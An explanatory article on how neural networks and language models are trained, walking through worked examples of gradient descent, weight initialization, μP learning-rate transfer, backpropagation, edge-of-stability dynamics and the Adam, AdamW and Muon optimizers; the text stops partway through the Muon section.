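# How machine learning systems are trained: starting system, update rule, evaluation signal and repetition

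## The training loop and a small example

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function does some task well. This process is called training. Nearly every AI system in wide use today was built this way, from spam filters and photo search to the large language models behind chatbots. Although these systems differ enormously in size and purpose, the training procedure differs much less, and a person can work through its smallest form in a few minutes with pencil and paper.

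The function is called a model. It takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. For a photograph, the input is a list of brightness values, and the output might be a single number for how likely the picture is to show a cat. The model computes its output through a fixed arrangement of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, which engineers call the architecture. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are the weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights, but Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes them as still "just functions at heart".

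In ordinary programming, a programmer who wants to convert miles to kilometers writes down the rule, multiply by 1.609, and the computer applies it. That only works when somebody knows the rule, and nobody knows how to write one down for recognizing a cat. In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure that measures how badly the model is doing and adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who built one of the first such programs, complained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that programmers otherwise had to specify every method "in minute and exact detail", and hoped that learning from experience would spare them much of the work. People still program the training procedure explicitly, but not the final values of the weights, so the popular slogan that Samuel wanted computers to learn "without being explicitly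 programmed" is a little misleading. The phrase does not appear in the main text of the 1959 paper.

Training also differs from the later use of the model. When training ends, the developers save the weights and run the model without changing them. A conversation with a chatbot, for example, does not change its weights, which may have been set months earlier, although a company may keep the text and use it in another round of training.

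### The four parts of the loop

A training run needs four things:

1. An initial system, meaning an architecture together with a starting value for every weight. The starting values are usually random, so the untrained model's output is close to useless.
2. An evaluation signal, a number that scores the model's output. If training tries to lower the number, it is a loss. If training tries to raise it, it is a reward.
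3. An update rule, also called an optimizer: a formula that works out how much to change each weight, and in which direction, to improve the score.
4. Repetition. The computer scores the changed model, updates it again, and goes on until the budget runs out or the model meets some test for stopping.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides the same material slightly differently, into architecture, data, task and learning rule. It counts the starting weights as part of the learning rule, but the choice of division makes little difference.

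Evaluation signals come in two kinds. When people have examples of the output they want, such as photographs already labeled "cat" or "not cat", a loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. Sometimes nobody can supply the right output in advance, but the result of an attempt is easy to judge, such as whether a game was won or whether code passed its tests. The model then makes attempts and a reward scores them, which is the basis of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic is similar in both cases, since raising a reward is the same as lowering its negative.

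### One run by hand

One of the simplest models that can be trained is y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output, and w is the only weight. The training data are two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the output should be 2 when the input is 1, and 4 when the input is 2. The correct value of w is 2, and the goal is for the computer to find it from the examples without being given the answer.

The weight starts at 0, so the model outputs 0 for both inputs. It misses the first target by 2 and the second by 4. A common loss for examples like these is the mean squared error: square each miss and take the average. The squares are 4 and 16, so the loss is 10. For any other value of w the same recipe gives

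loss = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)².

The update rule uses the gradient to determine which way to move w. The gradient is the list of slopes that measure how the loss responds to a slight change in each weight. With one weight, the list has one entry. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss from 10 to about 9.9, a drop of roughly 0.1 for a change of 0.01, so the slope is about −10. Calculus gives the exact slope at any w as 5(w − 2), which is −10 at w = 0. The minus sign means that a slight increase in w lowers the loss.

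The rule is then to move each weight against its slope:

new w = old w − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate sets the size of the move. Here it is 0.1, so the first update takes w from 0 to 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. One such update is a step. The next few go like this:

| Step | w before | Outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 | Loss | Gradient | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
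| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 | 1.875 |

Each step halves the distance between w and 2, which cuts the loss to a quarter. The weight approaches 2 but never reaches it, so someone has to choose when to stop. If training stops once the loss falls below 0.001, it ends after seven steps with w at about 1.984.

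The 2 in the slope 5(w − 2) comes from the two examples, and it appears only when the computer puts them into the general formula for the slope (the average of 2x(wx − y) over the examples). Besides that formula, the program contains the form y = wx, a formula for the loss, a starting value, a learning rate and a stopping test. None of these gives a target value for w. If the same program receives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, w goes 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and on toward 3.

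People did choose the form of the answer in advance. This model can only multiply its input by a constant, and training cannot change that. With the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4), which follow the rule "square the input", w settles near 1.8 and the loss stops falling at 0.4, because no single multiplier fits both pairs. A run set to stop only when the loss is below 0.001 would never end, which is one reason real runs have a budget.

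A batch is the group of examples used to compute a single step. The run above used both pairs every time. With a batch of just (1, 2), the slope at w = 0 would have been −4 and the first step would have taken w to 0.4. With just (2, 4), the slope would have been −16 and the step would have taken w to 1.6. Both steps move w in the right direction, and the two slopes average to −10, the slope for the full data. A small batch therefore gives a rough but usable estimate of the full gradient. With billions of examples, engineers accept a rough estimate to avoid going through all the data for every step.

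A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in the run. In this example, the checkpoint after step 3 would be a file containing the number 1.75. Engineers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and so that they can compare the model with its earlier versions.

Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Suppose they held out the pair (3, 6). After seven steps, the model outputs about 5.95 for an input of 3, close to the correct output of 6. If the correct output were 9 instead, the training loss would be the same, and only the held-out pair would reveal the error.

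### From one weight to billions

A larger model goes through the same steps. Its gradient has one slope for every weight, and the update rule changes all the weights at once. But a person can no longer easily tell what the model does by looking at its weights, as they could see from w = 1.984 that the small model doubles its input.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a small network trained to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs reads the same in both directions. The inputs fed two intermediate units, which fed one output unit, and the network had 17 adjustable numbers. The weights began as random values between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution that the researchers had not designed but could understand. The weights from the six inputs to one of the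 intermediate units were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs in mirrored positions have equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero and leaves both intermediate units off. Any other pattern leaves a remainder, which switches on one of the two units and suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so the remainders from different pairs of inputs cannot cancel out.

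They also trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, which together yield 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunt is. They used 100 of the facts for training and held out the other four, and the network got all four right. Four facts make a tiny test by present standards, but the result showed a network giving correct answers it had not seen in training. Here too the researchers could partly interpret the weights. One unit mostly separated the English people from the Italians, and another coded for generation.

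This kind of reading gets much harder with a language model, even a toy one. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026) trains and runs a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. The model has 4,192 weights. About a minute of training on a laptop lowers its loss from around 3.3 to around 2.37, and it can then make up plausible new names. Karpathy writes of what the file leaves out, "Everything else is just efficiency". This is a fair description of the basic loop, but a commercial chatbot also goes through further stages of training that microgpt does not have. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a bigger Karpathy project that includes more of these stages. The project's roughly 8,000 lines of code can produce a model that can more or less hold a conversation, after four hours on rented hardware at a cost of about $100.

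So the part that people write stays short enough for one person to read, but the weights do not. Reading 100 billion weights at one per second would take more than three thousand years, and the reader would learn little, because a single weight in a large network rarely stands for anything by itself. Each weight has a small effect on many outputs, and that effect depends on the values of the other weights. Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss during training. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, which is partly why they expect a proper theory of training to emerge.

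### Where the method came from

The update rule is older than machine learning. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) studied how to find the experimental setting that gives a desired average result when every measurement is noisy. One application was finding the dose that produces a response in, say, half of all subjects, when each trial shows only whether the subject responded. Their method starts from any guess x₁ and corrects it after each trial by xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ), where α is the desired average, yₙ is the latest result, and the step sizes aₙ shrink like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. In this test, a response lowers the next dose and a failure to respond raises it. They proved that under certain conditions the guesses converge to the right value from any starting point. Replacing yₙ with a noisy measurement of the loss's slope and α with zero gives the update from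 the example above, with a learning rate that shrinks over time. Robbins and Monro also allowed for averaging a group of observations before each correction, as training on batches does.

Frank Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) proposed a network of simple units with largely random connections. Active units gained strength, so the same stimulus became more likely to produce the same response again. Anything the network retained would be stored in its connections, not as a picture of the stimulus. Samuel's checkers program scored board positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted the weights as it played against a copy of itself. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a program could outplay the person who wrote it. Samuel fixed one term by hand, the one for having more pieces than the opponent, because it defined the task. With its sign reversed, the program would have learned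 to play give-away checkers. These early systems lacked a good way to train the intermediate units of a layered network, whose correct outputs aren't known in advance. Backpropagation made this possible by working backward from the error at the output to calculate the error's slope with respect to every weight. Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos had published earlier versions, but the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues did the most to popularize the method. Backpropagation remains the standard way to compute the gradient for a neural network.

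## The starting system: architecture and initial weights

Before training begins, people choose the model's architecture and size, and a computer sets its initial weights at random. For a neural network, size mostly means width (how many numbers it handles in parallel) and depth (how many layers of calculation it applies in a row). For a language model, people also choose a vocabulary of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The computer draws each initial weight from a probability distribution that people choose. A number called the seed determines the draws, so a rerun can start from the same weights. A different seed usually produces a model that scores similarly but behaves differently in some respects.

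### A transformer in outline

Nearly every large language model is a transformer or a close variant of one. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The lists then pass through layers that each have two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from each list, compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and mixes the corresponding values, with a larger share from those whose keys match better. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by a large grid of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another grid. Each block adds its output to the list it received instead of replacing it, which is called a skip connection. After the last layer, a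 final grid of weights produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Width and depth largely determine the number of weights. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as about 12N²L for width N and depth L, excluding the embeddings. For a mid-sized version of GPT-3 with a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32, this formula gives 6.4 billion. The model has 6.7 billion weights in total.

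### Why the weights cannot start equal

The one-weight model in the opening example could start at 0, but a network with several units side by side cannot. Suppose an input x feeds two units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight, and the network then multiplies each result by a further weight and adds the two products to get the output. If all four weights start at 0.5, with x = 1 and a target of 2, each unit produces 0.5, so the output is 0.5. The slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (0.5 − 2) = −3. The slope for each of the four weights is then −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 they all move to 0.65.

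The two units are still identical, so they will get the same update at every later step. A thousand such units could compute no more than one could. Starting all the weights at zero is worse, because the slope for each weight includes the other weight on its path as a factor. Every slope is then zero, and no weight changes. Random starting values make the units different, which researchers call symmetry breaking.

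### How large the random values should be

The random values also need a suitable spread. A unit with n inputs computes the sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose the weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance s². Each product then has mean zero and a variance of s² times the average squared input, and the variances of the n products add up:

variance of y = ns² × (average of x²).

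Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ns², where n is the number of inputs and s is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With 4,096 inputs and s = 1/64, that factor is 1 and the variance doesn't change. If s is 1/32 instead, the factor is 4, and over 32 layers the variance grows by a factor of 4³², or about 10¹⁹. If s is 1/128, the variance shrinks by the same factor. Training fails in both cases, because the numbers overflow or the gradient shrinks to almost zero.

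In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why deep networks trained poorly from random starting weights. A common recipe drew each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The weights then had a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cut the signal's variance to about a third. Gradients pass back through the same weights, but each backward sum runs over the layer's outputs instead of its inputs. Keeping the forward signal steady therefore requires a weight variance of 1/n_in, while keeping the gradients steady requires 1/n_out, where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs. Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise of 2/(n_in + n_out), which satisfies both conditions when all layers have the same width.

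Their derivation assumes that each unit passes on its sum unchanged. Many networks instead use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero and so halves the average squared signal. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, made up for the loss by doubling the variance of the initial weights to 2/n. Under the Glorot rule, the squared signal halves at each ReLU layer, so after 30 layers the signal is about 33,000 times too small. In their experiments, a 30-layer image classifier learned under the He rule but stalled completely under the Glorot rule. With 22 layers, both rules worked, but training started faster under the He rule. In a 14-layer network, the final error rates were almost the same, at 33.8% and 33.9%. The starting scale seems to have mattered mainly for whether training worked at all.

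Modern architectures are less sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. A normalization layer rescales the signal to a standard size, so an error of scale in one layer does not multiply through the next. Skip connections help because each block adds to the signal. If 64 blocks each add a variance of 1 to a signal that starts with a variance of 1, the total is 65, far below 10¹⁹. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use a standard deviation of 0.02 for models of several sizes. By the formula above, 0.02 is right only for layers with 2,500 inputs. With 4,096 inputs per layer, a stack of 32 layers without normalization or skip connections would multiply the variance by about 7 million.

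### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Normalization and skip connections keep the signal in range at the start of training, but how much the signal changes once training updates the weights still depends on the model's width. The best learning rate therefore usually differs between a narrow model and a wide one. Developers cannot find the best rate by trial and error at full size because, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out, they can typically afford only one run of a frontier model at the largest scale.

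The shift comes from the same sum as before. The initial weights have no relation to the inputs, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. But in an update, the slope for each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the weights move in directions that match their inputs, and the changes add up without canceling. Suppose every input is +1 or −1, and the update rule is Adam, a common choice for language models, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 when n is 256 and by about 4.1 when n is 4,096. The wider layer needs a learning rate 16 times smaller to change the sum by the same amount.

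Embeddings are an exception. The model looks them up instead of summing over the width, so a step changes each number in an embedding by about 0.001 at any width. If engineers divide the whole model's learning rate by 16 to protect the other layers, the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, derived the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of scaling rules that let every part of a network change as much as possible without diverging as the width grows. In their tests on small image classifiers, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/width in the standard setup but stayed constant under μP. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list four differences between the standard setup and μP for transformers trained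 with a version of Adam. In the table, n is the width and d is the length of a query or key.

| Setting | Standard setup | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embeddings | shrinks as 1/n | same at every width |
| Learning rate of the normalization layers | shrinks as 1/n | same at every width |
| Initial variance of the output weights | shrinks as 1/n | shrinks as 1/n² |
| Divisor for the query–key comparison | √d | d |

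*Tensor Programs V* (2022), the follow-up to Yang and Hu's paper, used the rules to tune large models by applying μP, searching for good settings on a narrow model and copying them to the wide one. The researchers searched on a model of width 256 with 40 million weights and used the result to train the 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 shape described above. The search took 7% as much compute as the training run. The large model reached a held-out loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 on a range of tests. The rerun is an imperfect baseline because it mistakenly used a different form of attention and also ran at lower numerical precision. On a smaller translation task, copying settings without μP made training diverge.

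Nobody had fully explained why the best settings for a small model also worked for a big one. The small model has to be large enough for its best settings to match the big model's, but its outputs must still be clearly worse, or there would be no point in training the big one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) provides part of the explanation by proving that, in networks without nonlinear functions, the best learning rate under μP settles at a constant above zero as the width grows.

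Developers adopted the method anyway. In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list the developers of Falcon and Command A among those who used variants of it. They also note that Llama 4's developers used an internal technique called MetaP, and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest its developers used μP.

### How far the transfer holds

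μP was a theory of width, and depth has proved harder. For *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers tuned a 12-layer image model under μP and reused its learning rate on larger ones. It carried over well to wider models of similar depth, but not to a much deeper one. The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by a factor that shrinks with the depth L before adding it to the signal. Yang and others had argued that 1/√L was the best factor in practice and that no factor would make settings carry over fully. Dey and colleagues found that 1/L did, from 2 layers to 128. They call this version CompleteP. In models with about 1.5 billion weights outside the embeddings, it reached the same loss as μP with 12% less computation at the best shape and 34% less at 179 layers.

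Results from 2026 mostly support some correction for depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with a depth correction. The best loss at each depth was about the same with or without the correction, so its benefit was easier tuning. Still, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the literature as divided on whether settings carry over from one depth to another.

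There is also doubt about why μP works across width. Kosson and colleagues measured how closely the updates line up with the inputs in language models of up to a billion weights, and found that μP's assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. Each batch contained about a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer, so most of the change in a layer's output for a given token came from other tokens, whose contributions partly cancel. After that early period, weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, kept training similar across widths. By their account, μP's main benefit is that it makes early updates smaller, and they could largely reproduce this benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start.

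Kalra and Barkeshli reached a different conclusion by testing all 16 combinations of the four changes in the table. Raising the embeddings' learning rate was enough to make the standard setup match μP, and lowering it under μP brought back the instabilities. They also got reliable transfer from some setups without weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with the account of Kosson and colleagues. But their models had at most about a billion weights, and they ran each setting with only one seed.

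The most direct challenge comes from Zhou and colleagues, who worked at a larger scale. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights at various learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the data lowers the rate by about 22%, and doubling the model lowers it by about 14%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and at both sizes the formula beat settings transferred under μP. After a final stage of training, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

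Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing from giving the embeddings their own learning rate, which conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The architecture may be part of the reason. The models Zhou's team trained normalize the queries and keys, and when the team removed that step, the growth with width that μP was meant to prevent came back. Newer designs may therefore already provide some of μP's benefit. All the team's models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so the result may not hold for ordinary transformers. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, however, reports that μP, together with a cube-root rule for the length of the run, sets the learning rate for mixtures of experts without further tuning. Both approaches tune on small models and extrapolate, but they use different rules to do so.

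### Starting from trained weights

Only the first stage of a language model's training needs random weights. Each later stage starts from the weights produced by the one before it. Zhou and colleagues, for example, began their final stage with the weights from the main run, lowered the learning rate to a tenth, and trained on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio described the pretraining of that time as "a particular form of initialization".

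Trained weights do not raise the problems of symmetry and scale in the same way, because the units already differ and the signal already has a workable size. They also retain what the model has learned, which can help or hinder the next stage of training. Reinforcement learning in particular depends on what the starting model can already do. The architecture and vocabulary usually carry over too.

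A trained model can supply the starting weights for a larger one. The method in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) places the small model's weights inside the larger model's weight grids and fills the remaining space with zeros. It then shrinks the copied weights so that they dominate less, and adds small random changes so that the new weights contribute. Without those changes, new units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero would have no slope to follow, like the all-zero network above.

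## The update rule: how an error changes the weights

Each training step uses a single number, the loss, to determine a separate change for every weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient, and current update rules convert it into changes in quite different ways.

### Backpropagation by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two intermediate units (A and B) and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 2. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, which changes nothing here because both sums are positive. The forward pass goes like this:

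- Unit A has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.
- Unit B has weights −0.5 and 0.5, so its value is −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5.
- The output weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so the output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.
- The loss is the squared error, (1 − 2)² = 1.

The backward pass starts at the loss and uses the chain rule from calculus. If a affects b and b affects c, the slope of c with respect to a is the slope of c with respect to b times the slope of b with respect to a. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, and the remaining slopes are calculated from this value.

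| Slope of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight for A | −2 × A's value of 1 | −2 |
| Output weight for B | −2 × B's value of 0.5 | −1 |
| A's value | −2 × output weight of 0.6 | −1.2 |
| B's value | −2 × output weight of 0.8 | −1.6 |
| A's two weights | −1.2 × inputs of 1 and 2 | −1.2 and −2.4 |
| B's two weights | −1.6 × inputs of 1 and 2 | −1.6 and −3.2 |

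If B's sum had been negative, ReLU would have set its value to zero, and no weight leading into or out of B would have changed in this step.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the output weights become 0.62 and 0.81, A's weights become 0.512 and 0.274, and B's become −0.484 and 0.532. The new output is 1.127, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.762. The slopes alone predict a fall to 0.75, but the actual fall is slightly smaller because the slopes change as the weights move.

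Backpropagation saves computation by reusing intermediate results. Every row of the table uses the −2, and the slopes for both of A's weights use the −1.2. Each weight takes part in one multiplication in the forward pass and about two in the backward pass. One of those two carries the slope back to the previous layer, and the other combines a slope with a stored value to give the weight's own slope. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, regardless of the network's size. Changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring the loss again would also give the slopes, but it would take a billion extra forward passes for a model with a billion weights. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the computer has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

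### The noise in a batch

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the basic update rule with the gradient averaged over a random batch:

w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B,

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and each g is the gradient for one example. The batch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, give the standard result that the variance of this error is proportional to 1/B if the examples are independent. The typical size of the error is then proportional to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large only halves the noise.

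The noise can keep a weight from settling. In the model y = wx, the total squared error on the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 4) is lowest at w = 1.8, where their slopes of 1.6 and −1.6 cancel. With one pair per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the next step moves w to either 1.64 or 1.96, and w keeps moving around 1.8 unless the learning rate shrinks. This is one reason developers lower the learning rate late in training.

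It also means the best learning rate depends on the batch size. Khona's team multiplies the learning rate by √(B′/B) when the batch size changes from B to B′, which keeps the random part of each update at the same scale. Others scale the learning rate in direct proportion to batch size, but the team considers the square root safer for very large jumps. In a mixture of experts, the noise also differs between parts of one model, because if each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, an average expert receives only about 3% of the batch.

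### How large a step can be

Suppose the loss is a quadratic, L = ½S(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best weight and S is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as w changes. The gradient is S(w − w\*), so one step of gradient descent gives

new error = (1 − ηS) × old error,

where the error is w − w\*. The error shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so for a positive learning rate the condition is

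η < 2/S.

In the y = wx example, the curvature is 5 and the limit on the learning rate is 0.4. A learning rate of 0.1 halves the error at each step, and 0.2 removes it in one step. At 0.3 the weight overshoots but still converges. At 0.5 each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so w goes from 0 to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, and the loss grows without bound.

With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit on the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a valley whose curvature is 20 across and 1 along the floor. The limit is 2/20 = 0.1. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error across the valley by −0.8 and the error along it by 0.91 at each step, so both shrink. At 0.11 the multipliers are −1.2 and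 0.89. The weights still make progress along the floor, but their swings across the valley grow and the run diverges.

### Training at the edge of stability

Near any point, a quadratic approximates a neural network's loss. When Cohen's team trained networks on the full data at every step, the largest curvature, or sharpness, kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or slightly above that value. They named this regime the edge of stability. The natural guess had been that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

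In one run, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as they do on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, though not at every step. When the researchers cut the learning rate in a similar run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. Some learning rates were small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold, but training took 3,700 steps at one of them, compared with 1,000 at a larger rate.

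The swings prevent divergence. Suppose x is the position across a narrow valley, so that the loss contains the term ½Sx², and the curvature S depends on the other weights. The slope of this term with respect to S is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley. Any swing therefore pushes the other weights toward lower curvature, and a larger swing pushes them harder. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, the swings shrink.

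Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a prediction. Over time the swings to the left and right average out, but their squares do not, so the averaged path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness and σ² is the average squared swing. The value of σ² is whatever keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. They call the resulting path the central flow. In their tests on several types of network, it closely matched the smoothed loss curves and stayed near the real weights, while the standard equation without the ½σ²∇S term drifted away. Along the central flow, the loss falls steadily even when the measured loss jumps about.

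Their derivation was informal, covered only training on the full data, and did not explain why the sharpness rises. Work in 2026 has filled some of these gaps. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent in one regime. Litman's *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes an explanation for why training moves toward the threshold from any starting point. Alternative equations do about as well. *Rod Flow* (2026) did better than the central flow on one type of network and somewhat worse on two others, and *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the brief overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the threshold.

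Real training is more complicated because it uses batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD a curvature measured on individual batches settles at 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss usually stays lower. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at various learning rates. In their example, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, even though real training could continue.

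They often found this, but it disappeared with small batches and after a large enough cut in the learning rate. Extremely high rates took training well past the edge and gave a worse final loss. They also had to correct for directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downward and the quadratic diverges at any learning rate. So the 2/S rule describes a real influence on language-model training, but an engineer cannot use it to predict when a run will fail.

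### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

In the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, the steep direction restricts the learning rate to 0.1, though the floor alone would tolerate almost 2. Momentum is an old remedy. The computer keeps a running sum m of past gradients and moves along that:

m ← βm + g
w ← w − ηm

With the common setting β = 0.9, m grows to about 10 times the size of the slope if the slope stays the same, but settles at about half its size if the slope flips sign at every step. The weights therefore move faster along the floor and swing less across it. Momentum also raises the stability limit from 2/S to (2 + 2β)/S, or from 0.4 to 0.76 for y = wx.

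Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, goes further and gives each weight its own scale. It keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square. At step t:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, and the third line corrects for that. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. At the first step m̂ is exactly g and v̂ is exactly g², so the weight moves by η × g/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly η in one direction or the other. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸:

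| Gradient | Size of Adam's first change | Size of plain gradient descent's change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00099999 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.00100000 | 0.01 |

The gradients differ by a factor of 10,000, but Adam's changes are practically the same. On later steps, the size of the change depends mostly on how consistent the gradient is. A steady gradient moves the weight by about η per step, while one that flips sign each time moves it by only about 5% of η, because the opposite signs nearly cancel in m but not in v.

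AdamW adds weight decay:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

With η = 0.001 and a typical λ of 0.1, each weight loses 0.01% of its value per step. An earlier method added the decay to the gradient, so Adam's division by √v̂ weakened the decay for weights with large gradients. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same proportion, and it became the standard optimizer for language models. Its main drawback is memory use, since it stores two extra numbers for each weight.

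### Muon

Adam treats each weight in a layer separately, but the layer uses its weights together, as a grid (a matrix) that turns one list of numbers into another. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the weights as a matrix when updating them.

Suppose a layer has four weights, and the running average of their gradients is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix turns the list (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its strengths, called singular values, are 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Adam's first step on such a gradient would keep only the signs, giving a matrix of four 1s. That matrix has strengths of 2 and 0, so the step would make no change in the second direction. Muon sets both strengths to about 1, so its update is close to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

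This operation is called orthogonalization. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths and U and V hold the directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ. Without this step, a few strong directions can dominate the update. *MuonIO* (2026) describes Muon's update as the one that most reduces the loss, as estimated from the slopes, with a penalty on the update's largest strength.

Calculating U and V exactly is slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and repeats a formula that uses only multiplication and addition:

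X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

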